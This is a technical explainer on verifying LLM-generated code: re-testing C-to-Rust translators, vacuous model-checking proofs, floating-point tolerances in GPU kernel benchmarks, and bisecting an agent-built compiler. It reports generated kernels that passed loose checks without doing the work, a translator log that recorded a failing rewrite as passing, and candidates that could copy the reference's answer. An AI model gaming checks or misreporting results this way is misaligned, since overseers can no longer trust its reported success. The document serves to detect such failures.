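Developers of tools that translate C into Rust usually report a success rate, the share of translations that pass the tool's own check. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined how far those checks can be trusted. He started from 69 candidate systems and kept the 34 that use a language model to write or repair the Rust and report a success rate from an automatic check. He re-tested the eleven for which both the original C and the system's Rust had been released in a form he could run.

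For each system he built both programs, ran them on the same inputs and compared everything a user could observe, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. Fixed scripts produced nearly all the inputs. Functions received numbers at the ends of their range, next to powers of two and some in between. Command-line programs received single options and pairs of options, with files that were empty, large or full of non-text bytes. He counted a difference only where the C standard defines what the original should do, and grouped differences with the same cause into one *defect*.

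All eleven systems had released defective translations. The table gives the results, and its last column shows how many planted bugs his own harness caught.

| Translator | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by its own check | Planted bugs caught in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (integer functions), 60% (others) |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% (integer functions) |
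| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | No figure |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | No record | No figure |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | No record | No figure |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | No record | 91% |

The 126 defective translations contain 160 defects. Hassnain classifies 93 of them as outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In most of the rest, the Rust code follows a bug fix or a recorded answer that conflicts with the C code.

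The systems' own checks accepted 86 of the defective translations, including 56 with an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. For three of the other five, the check ran such an input but compared only part of the result. Most of these failures therefore came from the choice of inputs. FLOURINE's fuzzer rejected all six of that system's defective files, but its developers mistakenly released them as successes.

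Three of the defects show how an input set can miss an error that looks obvious afterwards. VERT translated a function for hexagonal numbers, which are 1, 6, 15 and so on. The C computes *n*(2*n* − 1). The Rust adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*². For *n* = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The two formulas agree only when

*n*² = *n*(2*n* − 1),

which means *n* = 0 or *n* = 1. Any larger input exposes the error, provided that the result fits in the integer type.

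C2SaferRust's Rust translation of `tail`, a standard utility that prints the end of a file, has a different kind of fault. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes, but the translation prints the last three lines. It stores the `-c` option in a new local variable, while the rest of the program still reads the old global one. The system's log records this rewrite as passing, but when Hassnain reran the system's tests, one failed because of it.

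Syzygy translated a file compressor called Zopfli from C to Rust. Given an empty file, the C version writes a short closing block because its loop always runs at least once, but the Rust version writes nothing. Syzygy reported a million successful random tests, but every input had between 10 and 10 million characters. By the rule of three, those tests give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate for files in that size range, which doesn't cover empty files.

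These counts are somewhat uncertain because an AI assistant grouped the differences into defects and decided which to exclude. When Hassnain labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's answers, he agreed with it about the cause of all nine defects among them, but they disagreed on whether two of the 12 cases should count. Several of the translators date from 2024 and used the models of that time, so the counts are a poor guide to what a current model would produce, but the gaps in the checks matter whichever model wrote the code.

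### Inputs that the repair loop never saw

Many translators run a repair loop like the one in Bun's port, in which a language model revises the code until every test passes. The final code is then guaranteed to pass those tests, so passing them is weak evidence about other inputs. Only *held-out inputs*, which were never run while the candidate was being written or repaired, can show whether a repair works more generally.

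The problem arises even if the model never sees the test inputs. Suppose that a wrong translation has a 5% chance of passing the check, and that the system discards each failure and asks for a new attempt. After 20 wrong attempts with unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one has slipped through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The system then stops and releases that one. It would fail a check on a fresh set of inputs of the same quality 95% of the time, because those inputs were not used to choose it.

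In 25 of the 34 systems that Hassnain surveyed, the repair loop runs code on test inputs, but only six systems report results on held-out inputs, and two of those six do so for only part of their translations. Almost all of Hassnain's own inputs were new to the systems, and 121 of the 160 defects appear only on inputs that the system's check had never run. In one case, AdaTrans accepted a program that crashes at *n* = 1, a value that none of its fuzzer's inputs reached.

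### Planting bugs to test the harness

When a harness reports no divergences, the program may be correct, or the harness may be too weak to detect the errors. *Mutation analysis* helps to distinguish these cases. The tester takes a program that agrees with the reference, plants one small bug in it and runs the harness again. She repeats this with many different bugs and counts how many the harness catches.

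Hassnain replaced comparison and arithmetic operators, for example `<` with `<=`, and changed constants by one. Some changes of this kind don't change the output. If a function returns −*x* when *x* < 0 and *x* otherwise, changing `<` to `<=` affects only the case *x* = 0, where both branches return 0. No test can catch such a change, so even an excellent harness may score below 100%.

His harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of the planted bugs. The harness for C2SaferRust had the lowest rate, even though it ran 8,574 cases on four utilities, compared with 47 in the system's own check. He couldn't show that 935 of the surviving bugs were harmless, and 619 of those were in code that none of his inputs ran. The number of test cases is evidently a poor measure of how many bugs a harness can find.

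Given these rates, 160 is a minimum. He found nine defects in C2SaferRust's utilities, and if real defects were as hard to catch as planted ones, the true number would be about 45. This is only a rough illustration, because real mistakes tend to be larger than a changed operator and may be easier to notice. The rates also make the rows of the table hard to compare. Most of the 280 FLOURINE translations without a known defect went through a fairly sensitive test, while the one C2SaferRust utility in which he found no defect could easily contain several.

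### Covering many inputs at once

Testing runs a program on one value at a time, while *symbolic execution* runs it on a symbol that stands for any value and builds a formula for the output. At each branch, it follows both paths and records the condition that leads to each. For the hexagonal numbers, the reference's formula is *n*(2*n* − 1) and a simplified version of the candidate's is *n*². A *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for an *n* for which the two formulas differ, such as 2. If no such value existed, the two programs would agree on every input, which random testing cannot establish.

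Loops make this difficult, because the number of repetitions may depend on the input. *Bounded model checking* deals with loops by writing out the loop body a fixed number of times. It then turns the whole program into one formula. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, give its general form, which in simplified notation is

*E* ∧ ¬*P*.

*E* describes every run of the program within the bound, and *P* is the property to prove, such as equal outputs. The solver looks for a run that satisfies *E* ∧ ¬*P* ("*E* and not *P*"), which is a run that breaks the property. If it finds one, the tester gets a concrete failing input. If none exists, the property holds for every run that *E* describes.

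Kani, Amazon's model checker for Rust, works this way. The tester writes a *proof harness*, which looks like an ordinary test except that the input stands for any value of a type rather than a particular number. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025) gives the example of a function that doubles a 32-bit integer and must return a "none" value if the result would be too large. One proof covers all of the about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

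This can be slow. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, tried to verify a ten-line function that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. They set a bound of 94, which is enough because the function's loop runs at most 93 times, but Kani hadn't finished after an hour. They then supplied a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every repetition, so that Kani no longer had to write the loop out. That took 0.54 seconds. But the solver couldn't complete the proof that the result divides both numbers, so they settled for proving that it is greater than zero, which would also be true of a function that always returned 1.

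If the bound is too low, Kani normally reports a failure, because it also checks that no loop needs more repetitions. Developers can remove that failure by assuming that inputs are small, but the proof then covers only those inputs, as *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) points out. Kolyakov and colleagues collected 2,005 harnesses and their settings from 24 open-source projects, most of them apparently written by people. Just over half set an explicit loop bound, and the typical largest bound was two. A bound of two may be enough for a simple function, but it is a reason to check what a successful proof covered.

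### Vacuous passes

A model checker can also report success when it has compared nothing. The harness specifies that outputs must be equal on every run that reaches the comparison. If no run reaches it, no run can violate that property, so the property is *vacuously true*. Delmas and colleagues warn that an assumption no input can satisfy makes any proof succeed, and they advise reviewing assumptions as carefully as the code.

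VERT, a tool for translating programs into Rust (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024), first makes a trusted reference by compiling the original program to WebAssembly, a low-level format, and converting the result to Rust by fixed rules. Because this reference is unreadable, a language model writes a readable candidate, and VERT compares the two by random testing and with Kani, a bounded model checker. Yang and colleagues reported that VERT raised the share of Claude 2's translations that passed bounded model checking from 1% to 42%.

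Hassnain found that the released Kani harness runs the candidate on the fixed number 12 before it creates the symbolic input for the reference. The comparison is therefore unreachable in all 21 defective translations that passed Kani, and none of the 90 passes in VERT's records reached it. The loop bound is a likely explanation. In what Yang and colleagues call "bounded" runs, Kani doesn't check whether a loop needed more repetitions. If the candidate needs 12 repetitions and the bound is lower, Kani drops that execution and everything after it without a warning.

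VERT's random tests offered little protection. The released command only replays saved inputs, and just two of the 506 benchmarks come with any. The records don't show whether the original passes came from this command or from a real fuzzing run, so the developers may have run more tests than they released. When Hassnain fuzzed each of the 36 defective integer functions for 30 seconds, the tool reported failures in 24, but only six of those failures were genuine differences.

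People make similar mistakes when they write harnesses by hand. Kolyakov and colleagues found errors in 35 harnesses from ten projects. They list 21 affected harnesses in four of the projects, all of which verified successfully. In one, the developer meant to separate two special addresses, *A* and *B*, from ordinary ones, but wrote a condition equivalent to "the address is not *A*, or it is not *B*". No address can equal both, so the condition is always true, and the proof for ordinary addresses excluded every input. Another harness, in Amazon's s2n-tls encryption library, was meant to check that two bytes combine into the right number. C applies `==` before `|`, so the check passes whenever the upper byte isn't zero, even if the number is wrong.

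An easy test can catch the worst of these cases. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes specifications for Kani. Whenever a proof succeeds, the system adds a requirement that is always false and runs Kani again. The second run should fail. If it succeeds, no execution reached the requirement, and the original proof was meaningless. This amounts to mutation analysis with one very obvious bug. Adding a similar requirement at VERT's comparison would have exposed the problem there.

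An always-false requirement would not have exposed the error in the hexagonal-number formula, though. VERT's harness allows the symbolic input to be only 0 or 1, the only two values at which *n*² and *n*(2*n* − 1) agree. Even if the harness had reached its comparison and used the same input on both sides, the wrong formula would have passed. The always-false requirement would have failed as it should, so the harness would have looked sound. Planting a subtler bug, such as *n*² in place of *n*(2*n* − 1), would have revealed that the range of inputs was too narrow. Of the 34 translators in Hassnain's survey, only Heimdall came with a report of how its check performed on translations that its developers knew to be wrong.

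## Deciding whether two outputs agree

After running both programs on an input, the harness has to decide whether their outputs match. For two totals in whole cents, an equality test is enough. Other outputs are harder to compare, because programs may print dates and times that change on every run, and two correct programs that use floating-point arithmetic often differ in the last few digits. The comparison has to allow for these differences to avoid false alarms, without being so loose that it accepts wrong programs.

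### Exact comparison

Exact comparison is the best choice whenever the outputs allow it, because it needs no tolerance. It suits whole numbers, text and files, and Kling used it for Ladybird's bytecode. It works only if the harness compares the whole output, and a few of the C-to-Rust checks that Hassnain re-tested compared only part of their output.

Suppose the invoice program also prints a report of what each customer owes. The old version lists customers in sign-up order, and the new one lists them alphabetically. The new version also leaves a space at the end of each line, and both print the time of the run. A byte-for-byte comparison fails on every report, even if all the amounts are right. The engineer therefore first *normalises* both reports, converting them to a common form by sorting the lines, stripping the trailing spaces and replacing the time of the run with a fixed word.

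Each of these steps discards information that could reveal a defect. If the report should list the largest debts first, sorting the lines hides errors in the order. Removing spaces is harmless here but would be a mistake for Python code, where indentation changes the meaning. Replacing the time hides errors such as printing last year's date. Where possible, it is safer to remove the cause of the variation, for example by giving both programs the same fixed clock so that their timestamps should match exactly. If the order doesn't matter, the harness should sort the lines but keep duplicates, since a customer who appears twice may get two bills.

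### Why correct floating-point programs differ

Computers store most fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The computer rounds any result that needs more digits, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In *half precision*, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, the numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, because the format has no 2,049. As a result,

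(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.

The order of addition matters a great deal on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. To add up a long list, a *kernel* (a small program that runs on a GPU) typically splits the list into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and then combines the partial sums. Two correct kernels with different block sizes add the same numbers in different orders, so they round differently.

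The number format also affects how closely two outputs can agree. *Single precision* has 24 significant binary digits and *double precision* has 53. Many AI models use BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only eight significant binary digits. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how far correct GPU results differ from a single-precision reference computed on an ordinary processor. Softmax, one of the operations in the table, turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1.

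| Correct operation | Largest error, single precision | Largest error, BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000000007 | 0.00003 |
| Convolution (an image filter) | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Matrix multiplication, inputs around 0.01 | 0.00000003 | 0.00006 |
| Matrix multiplication, inputs around 1 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| Matrix multiplication, inputs around 10 | 0.03 | 61 |

The last three rows show the same operation on 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. Making the inputs ten times larger makes each product, and so the error, about a hundred times larger. Errors also grow with the size of the matrix. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with inputs around 1, the largest BF16 error averaged 1.0. Rounding alone can cause an error that large, because BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so even a perfectly calculated 301 would be off by 1 once stored.

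### The usual tolerance rule

Most harnesses for numerical code accept a pair of outputs if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ atol + rtol·|*b*|.

Here *a* is the candidate's output and *b* is the reference's. The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed difference between them, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows a difference proportional to the size of *b*. PyTorch, a library for building AI models, implements this rule in `torch.allclose`, which requires every pair of corresponding numbers in the two outputs to pass.

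The rule needs both a relative tolerance (rtol) and an absolute tolerance (atol). With rtol = 0.01, an output of 300 may be off by 3, which leaves room for BF16 rounding. But if the true answer is 0, the relative term is also 0, and without atol the rule would reject an error of 10⁻¹⁷.

The trouble is that atol applies to every number, whatever its size. Suppose the true outputs are all near 0.005 and both tolerances are 0.01. For a program that returns only zeros,

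|0 − 0.005| = 0.005, and 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.01005.

The program passes on every input. So would one that returned −0.005, which has the wrong sign, or 0.015, which is three times the correct value. In general, an output of zero passes wherever |*b*| ≤ atol/(1 − rtol), a threshold of about 0.0101 here.

### Generated kernels that passed without doing the work

This happened with KernelBench, the standard benchmark for GPU kernels written by language models. Each of its 250 problems is a PyTorch program that the model must replace with a faster kernel. The benchmark runs the kernel on a few random inputs, all of the same *shape* (dimensions), and applies the rule to the outputs. It sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for single precision and 0.01 for 16-bit formats.

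Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, examined the first 60 problems in BF16. An output of all zeros passes four of them:

| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in BF16 | Zeros pass in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
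| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Agarwal and colleagues excluded four problems from their results because passing them is no evidence of correctness. In the softmax problem, for example, each output row has 393,216 numbers that add up to 1, so the average output is about 0.0000025, some 4,000 times smaller than the BF16 tolerance.

Two incorrect kernels that Agarwal and colleagues generated had passed the check on this problem. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual values were still small enough to pass. For two days, the team thought this kernel was their best result. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times as fast as PyTorch. They investigated it only because that speed would have required moving data faster than any GPU can.

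They now measure errors against the size of the whole output. If *y* is the list of true values and *ŷ* the candidate's, they require

‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ < 0.02,

where ‖*y*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The largest single error must also be less than 5% of the largest true value. For an output of zeros, both ratios equal 1, however small the true values are. In addition, they check how much of the output the candidate filled in and whether known properties hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues write that any one of these checks would detect both bad kernels. That seems wrong for the chunked softmax, which fills in its whole output and so should pass the check for missing values.

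Measuring error against the whole output also has a weakness. Suppose an output has 100 numbers, where one is 1,000 and the rest are 1. A candidate that gets the large number right and returns 2 for all the others has an overall error of about 0.01, and its largest single error is 0.1% of the largest value. It passes both limits with 99 of the 100 numbers wrong. It would fail the element-by-element rule, so a harness should use both kinds of comparison.

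Agarwal and colleagues also had false alarms. At one stage they divided errors by true values that were close to zero, which made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. In another case, the harness didn't reset the random-number generator before creating each program, so the reference and the candidate started with different random weights, and correct kernels showed errors of 140%.

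Running two trivial programs through a harness first exposes many of these problems. A program that returns zeros should fail, and a kernel known to be correct should pass. A known-correct kernel exposed four of the ten measurement mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues list.

### One tolerance for a whole kernel

A smaller tolerance may not help, because it may reject correct kernels. Yoo and colleagues tested this on two building blocks of language models, each of which chains several operations. The *attention* block combines information from different words in a text, and the *feed-forward* block processes each word separately. They planted five bugs in the attention block and six in the feed-forward block, and ran every version 20 times in BF16. At first they compared only the final outputs, with a fixed atol.

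For the attention block, an absolute tolerance (atol) of 0.001 rejected all 20 correct outputs. Raising it to 0.01 accepted them all, but then two of the five bugs always passed. For the feed-forward block, an atol of 0.01 rejected every correct output. At 0.1, the correct outputs passed, but so did two of the six bugs on every run and another on 15 of 20 runs.

Yoo and colleagues then compared the result of each operation inside the block. They set a separate tolerance for each operation by running the correct version 20 times and adding a margin to the largest error. This caught the bugs in 72 of 100 faulty attention runs, up from 60, and in 100 of 120 faulty feed-forward runs, up from 65. It raised no false alarms in BF16. In single precision the two methods did almost equally well, so checking each operation helps mainly in low-precision formats.

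To see whether any tolerance could have worked, they computed

gap = (smallest error of the buggy version) − (largest error of the correct version).

If the gap is positive, a tolerance between the two errors separates the versions perfectly on those runs, but no tolerance can do so if the gap is negative. One planted bug replaced GELU, a function that the feed-forward block applies to each number, with a rough approximation. The gap was 0.016 immediately after that step. Later operations shrank the error and added their own rounding, which brought the gap to −0.0022 at the end of the block, so only a comparison inside the block could catch this bug reliably.

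Some of the improvement did not depend on checking intermediate values. A bug in the feed-forward block's normalisation step produced a gap of 0.059 at the final output. A tolerance set from correct runs would have caught it there, but the fixed tolerance of 0.1 mostly missed it. That bug accounts for 15 of the 35 additional detections in the feed-forward block. Setting the tolerance from measurements therefore helps even when the harness has access only to the final output, which is common because fast kernels often merge several operations into one.

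### A double-precision reference and awkward shapes

The reference has rounding errors too. If it is another 16-bit kernel, the tolerance must cover both programs' errors. If the reference runs in double precision, its error is negligible, so the tolerance can be tighter without rejecting correct candidates.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, built a check around such a reference. It uses a different absolute tolerance for each combination of operation and number format, and it varies the shape of the inputs. Sarkar tested it on 15 correct kernels and nine with planted bugs modelled on mistakes that language models make. With 30 random cases per kernel and format, the check caught all the bugs and passed every correct kernel. Sarkar then added one more correct kernel and one more buggy one, repeated the test on five types of GPU, and got the same verdicts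 on all five.

The varied shapes mattered most for a bug in softmax. The kernel reads a row in a block whose length is a power of two, and fills any unused places with a padding value. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. The padding should be −∞, which adds nothing to the total, but the buggy kernel used 0, which adds *e*⁰ = 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the correct answer is 1/3 for each number, but the buggy kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers needs no padding, so the kernel returns the correct answer. It failed 13 of 30 random cases, but none of the ten in which Sarkar used only regular shapes.

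Sarkar planted this bug, but language models also make the same mistake. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated kernel that was supposed to average the exponentials of a list. It padded the list with zeros before taking exponentials, so each added zero contributed 1 to the sum.

Sarkar's other claim, that the usual fixed-shape check accepts all nine bugs, is less convincing. One buggy kernel leaves out the factor of 0.5 in GELU, which doubles every result. For an input of 1, it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84, while KernelBench's rule would allow a difference of less than 0.02, so the rule should catch the bug on ordinary inputs. The experiment shows that the new check works on these bugs, but it is weak evidence about how many wrong kernels existing benchmarks accept.

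Other harnesses vary more than the input shape. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a company's tool that tests each kernel in three number formats and on eight to ten shapes, then tries extreme values and dimensions such as 1,023 and 4,097, which don't divide evenly into blocks. Its correctness checks take about 30 seconds per kernel, so saving time is a poor reason to test only one shape. However, the paper reports no tests with planted bugs, so nobody knows what share of bugs the tool catches.

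KernelBenchX runs each task on ordinary random numbers and again with about one number in a thousand made 50 times larger. Wang and colleagues require *quantised* kernels, which save memory by storing numbers as small integers, to pass all three of their error measures. One of these, cosine similarity, does not depend on the output's scale, so a kernel that doubled every output value would score a perfect 1 on it but fail on relative error.

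### Tests that need no tolerance

Some mistakes count as failures at any tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes twelve tests, several of which use no tolerance. One runs a kernel five times on the same input and requires identical bytes each time. Another checks whether the kernel overwrites an earlier result by reusing the same memory.

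The most revealing test uses two special floating-point values, *infinity* and *NaN* ("not a number"). Infinity appears when a result is too large for the format, and NaN appears when a calculation such as 0/0 has no answer. Shah and Shrestha place both at known positions in the input. The candidate's output must then have NaNs and infinities in the same positions as the reference's, and the infinities must have the same signs.

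A tolerance rule handles special values such as NaN badly because any ordinary comparison with NaN is false. If a harness reports a divergence when |*a* − *b*| > tolerance, it never flags a NaN. If it reports a divergence unless |*a* − *b*| ≤ tolerance, it flags every NaN, even when both programs correctly return one. The harness should compare the positions of special values exactly and apply the tolerance only to the remaining numbers.

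Shah and Shrestha applied ten of their tests to 2,638 kernels from a public collection of model-written code. They call these kernels "accepted" because the collection records a speed-up for each, although it has no separate record of correctness. Overall, 62.1% failed at least one test, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) failed in a way that doesn't depend on a tolerance. The main failures were these:

| Test | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels tested |
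|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities in the right places | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Works on other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps a single-precision total when inputs are half precision | 352 | 13.8% |
| Same bytes on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

Most of the 39.5% comes from the first row, so the figure depends on whether ignoring a NaN counts as a defect. For example, a kernel that should replace negative numbers with zero might keep *x* when *x* > 0 and otherwise return 0. It would then turn a NaN into 0, because the comparison is false. Shah and Shrestha argue that this is dangerous because engineers use NaNs during training as a sign that something has gone wrong, and an ordinary number in place of a NaN hides the problem. They found two mistakes in their own code because of NaNs. They also point out that each kernel is supposed to be a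 drop-in replacement for a PyTorch program that passes NaNs on.

On the other hand, a kernel's author may never have meant it to handle such inputs, and many users will never supply them. Without this test, the share that fails regardless of tolerance drops from 39.5% to 8.7%. Some of the remaining failures may also be harmless, because parallel additions can finish in a different order on each run and change the last digits without any bug in the program. A figure of 8.7% would still be a lot of broken kernels in a collection that people use to train models, but 39.5% is best read as the share of kernels that behave differently from PyTorch.

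With both tolerances at 0.01, KernelBench's rule accepted 1,487 kernels that failed at least one of Shah and Shrestha's tests and rejected only 14 that passed them all. Tightening the single-precision tolerance to 0.0001 reduced the 1,487 to 1,263. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from inputs and properties that the standard check doesn't cover, which a better tolerance wouldn't fix. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken and eight to depend on the choice of tolerance. The remaining seven were outside the scope of the tests.

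For the tests that do need a tolerance, they calculate one from the number of additions:

atol ≈ 4*ε*√*N* × scale.

*N* is the number of values the kernel adds up, *ε* is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, and the scale reflects the size of the values. The square root appears because rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. For 1,024 additions in single precision, the formula gives about 0.000015 times the scale. The formula doesn't require a kernel already known to be correct, whereas a tolerance based on measurements does.

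Measured tolerances can also raise false alarms. Shah and Shrestha cite a follow-up by Sarkar that set each tolerance from the errors of correct kernels. This caught planted bugs in 82.4% of cases, up from 73.2%, but 20 of 1,882 cases with correct kernels failed, up from none.

### Inputs that make exact comparison possible

Sometimes the tester can choose inputs that cause no rounding. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L2*, do this for matrix multiplication in half precision. Each number in the result is a sum of products,

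*c* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*b*ₖ.

One way to test a half-precision matrix multiplication kernel is to fill both input matrices with random zeros and ones. Each product is then 0 or 1, so every output entry is a whole number. Half precision represents every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, and because no product is negative, a partial sum can't exceed the final one. If every final sum is below 2,048, a correct kernel makes no rounding error, whatever order it adds in, and the test can require its output to match the reference exactly.

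The harness ignores results above 2,048, so the share of ones in the inputs affects how many results it compares. With 16,384 products and equal numbers of zeros and ones, a quarter of the products are 1 and the typical sum is 4,096, so the harness would ignore nearly all the results. If only a quarter of the inputs are ones, the typical sum falls to 1,024 and the harness compares nearly all of them. Including −1 among the inputs would break the method, because a partial sum could rise above 2,048, lose accuracy and then fall back below the limit.

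A difference of 1 in a sum of 1,000 would pass the usual rule with both tolerances at 0.01, but it fails an exact comparison. This makes the method good at catching a kernel that skips or repeats a product. It can't replace tests on ordinary numbers, because a kernel that squared one of its inputs by mistake would still pass when every input is zero or one. A kernel that keeps its running total in half precision would also pass, even if it loses accuracy on realistic data. Softmax and other operations that produce fractions need a tolerance even when the inputs are whole numbers.

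### Correct programs on opposite sides of a threshold

A tolerance doesn't work when the output is a yes or a no. Suppose two programs add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in double precision and approve a request if the total is at most 0.6. One adds from the left, gets 0.6000000000000001 and rejects the request. The other adds from the right, gets 0.6 and approves it. Neither has a programming error, and the totals would agree under any sensible tolerance.

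*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) gave this problem its name and showed that when programs base decisions on comparisons of finite-precision results, nobody can guarantee that separately written versions will decide the same way. Changing the rule to "at most 0.6 plus a small margin" only moves the threshold, and totals very close to the new limit cause the same problem.

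A case from 2026 shows that a shared tolerance can even create the disagreement. Ron and colleagues had AI agents write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor from a set of radar points. Two of its conditions test whether three points form an angle that is far enough from a straight line. The reference measures the interior angle *θ* and checks whether

*θ* < π − *ε*,

where *ε* is the required distance from a straight line. Some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measure the angle on the other side, 2π − *θ*, and check whether

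2π − *θ* > π + *ε*.

In exact arithmetic these conditions are equivalent, since rearranging one gives the other. But the specification requires every comparison to use a function that treats two numbers as equal if their relative difference is small enough. A relative tolerance allows a larger absolute difference around a larger number, so it allows more around π + *ε* than around π − *ε*.

Suppose *ε* is 1 and the function ignores differences of up to one millionth of the threshold. The two thresholds are about 2.14 and 4.14, so the function ignores differences of up to 0.00000214 for the first and 0.00000414 for the second. If *θ* is 0.000003 below the first threshold, the difference is too large to ignore, so the reference counts *θ* as smaller and the condition holds. In the other version, the angle is 0.000003 above the second threshold. That difference is small enough to ignore, so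 the two numbers are treated as equal and the condition fails. Ron and colleagues counted such cases as failures because the output differed from the reference's, but they describe the specification as ambiguous about which angle to use.

A harness can reduce this kind of false alarm by comparing the numbers behind a decision as well as the decision itself. If both angles agree within rounding and lie very close to the threshold, the harness can label the case undecided instead of reporting a defect. It shouldn't ignore such cases, because a program that uses `<` where it needs `<=` goes wrong only at the threshold. Whole-number inputs can test the threshold without rounding error. With a limit of 6 and inputs of 1, 2 and 3, every order of addition gives exactly 6, so rounding can't cause a difference in the decision.

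### Keeping the candidate away from the reference

Every comparison so far assumes that the candidate computed its own answer. If the candidate instead obtains the reference's answer without computing it, the two outputs will agree perfectly. Changing the tolerance or number format can't detect this, so the harness has to prevent the candidate from getting the answer that way.

The harness should run the candidate and the reference in separate processes, so neither can read the other's data. It should give the candidate memory that holds nothing from earlier runs. It should choose the inputs only after the candidate's code is final, so the code can't contain precomputed answers. Both GPU audits used some of these protections. Shah and Shrestha ran each kernel in its own restricted process, and Agarwal and colleagues re-checked every claimed speed-up in an isolated process.

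Sarkar's harness saves the full input for each failure, so an engineer can rerun the same case even though the inputs are unpredictable. Running the two programs in separate processes makes it easier to give them different random weights by accident, as happened to Agarwal and colleagues. The harness can avoid this by generating the weights once and sending each process a copy.

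## Finding which side is wrong

When the two invoice functions return $2.62 and $2.63, an engineer can look up the rounding rule and read a few lines of code. In a program with thousands of files, she first has to find where the wrong value came from, and that can take longer than deciding which value is wrong.

### Narrowing down the suspect files

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from February 2026 that ran into this problem. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

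At first the agents could easily share the work, because the test suite contained hundreds of separate tests and each agent took a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on compiling a different small program, such as the database SQLite. The last goal, compiling the Linux kernel, was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

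Carlini solved this with GCC, which already compiled Linux correctly. A C compiler translates each source file separately, so one kernel can contain files from two compilers. His harness worked like this:

1. It picked files at random for the new compiler and compiled the rest, which was most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. It built the kernel and tested whether it worked.
3. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files from the new compiler.
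4. If the kernel failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again, which left fewer suspects.

Carlini doesn't say what share of the files went to the new compiler, but a small share makes sense when there are many bugs. Suppose the new compiler mistranslates 20 files. If it compiles a random half of the kernel's files, the chance of avoiding all 20 is about one in a million, so nearly every build fails, usually for several reasons. If it compiles 5% of the files, 36% of builds contain no mistranslated file and 38% contain exactly one, which is the easiest case to search. Different random sets also lead different agents to different bugs.

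In an example with eight files, the new compiler mistranslates only file 6. A kernel with files 5 to 8 from the new compiler and the rest from GCC fails, so the engineer compiles files 7 and 8 with GCC too. The kernel still fails, so the mistranslated file is either 5 or 6. She then compiles file 6 with GCC as well, and the kernel works, which shows that file 6 was the mistranslated one. Each build halves the number of files that could be at fault, so three builds are enough for eight files and 12 would be enough for 3,000.

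### Files that fail only together

Halving doesn't work if the kernel fails only when the new compiler translates both of two particular files. After using the first method, Carlini found such pairs with *delta debugging*, a family of techniques for shrinking a failing set to a small one that still fails. He doesn't say which version he used, but the table shows one way to do it when files 3 and 6 are the pair.

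| Build | Files from the new compiler | Kernel | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Fails | There is a bug somewhere |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Works | These files are fine on their own |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | Works | So are these |
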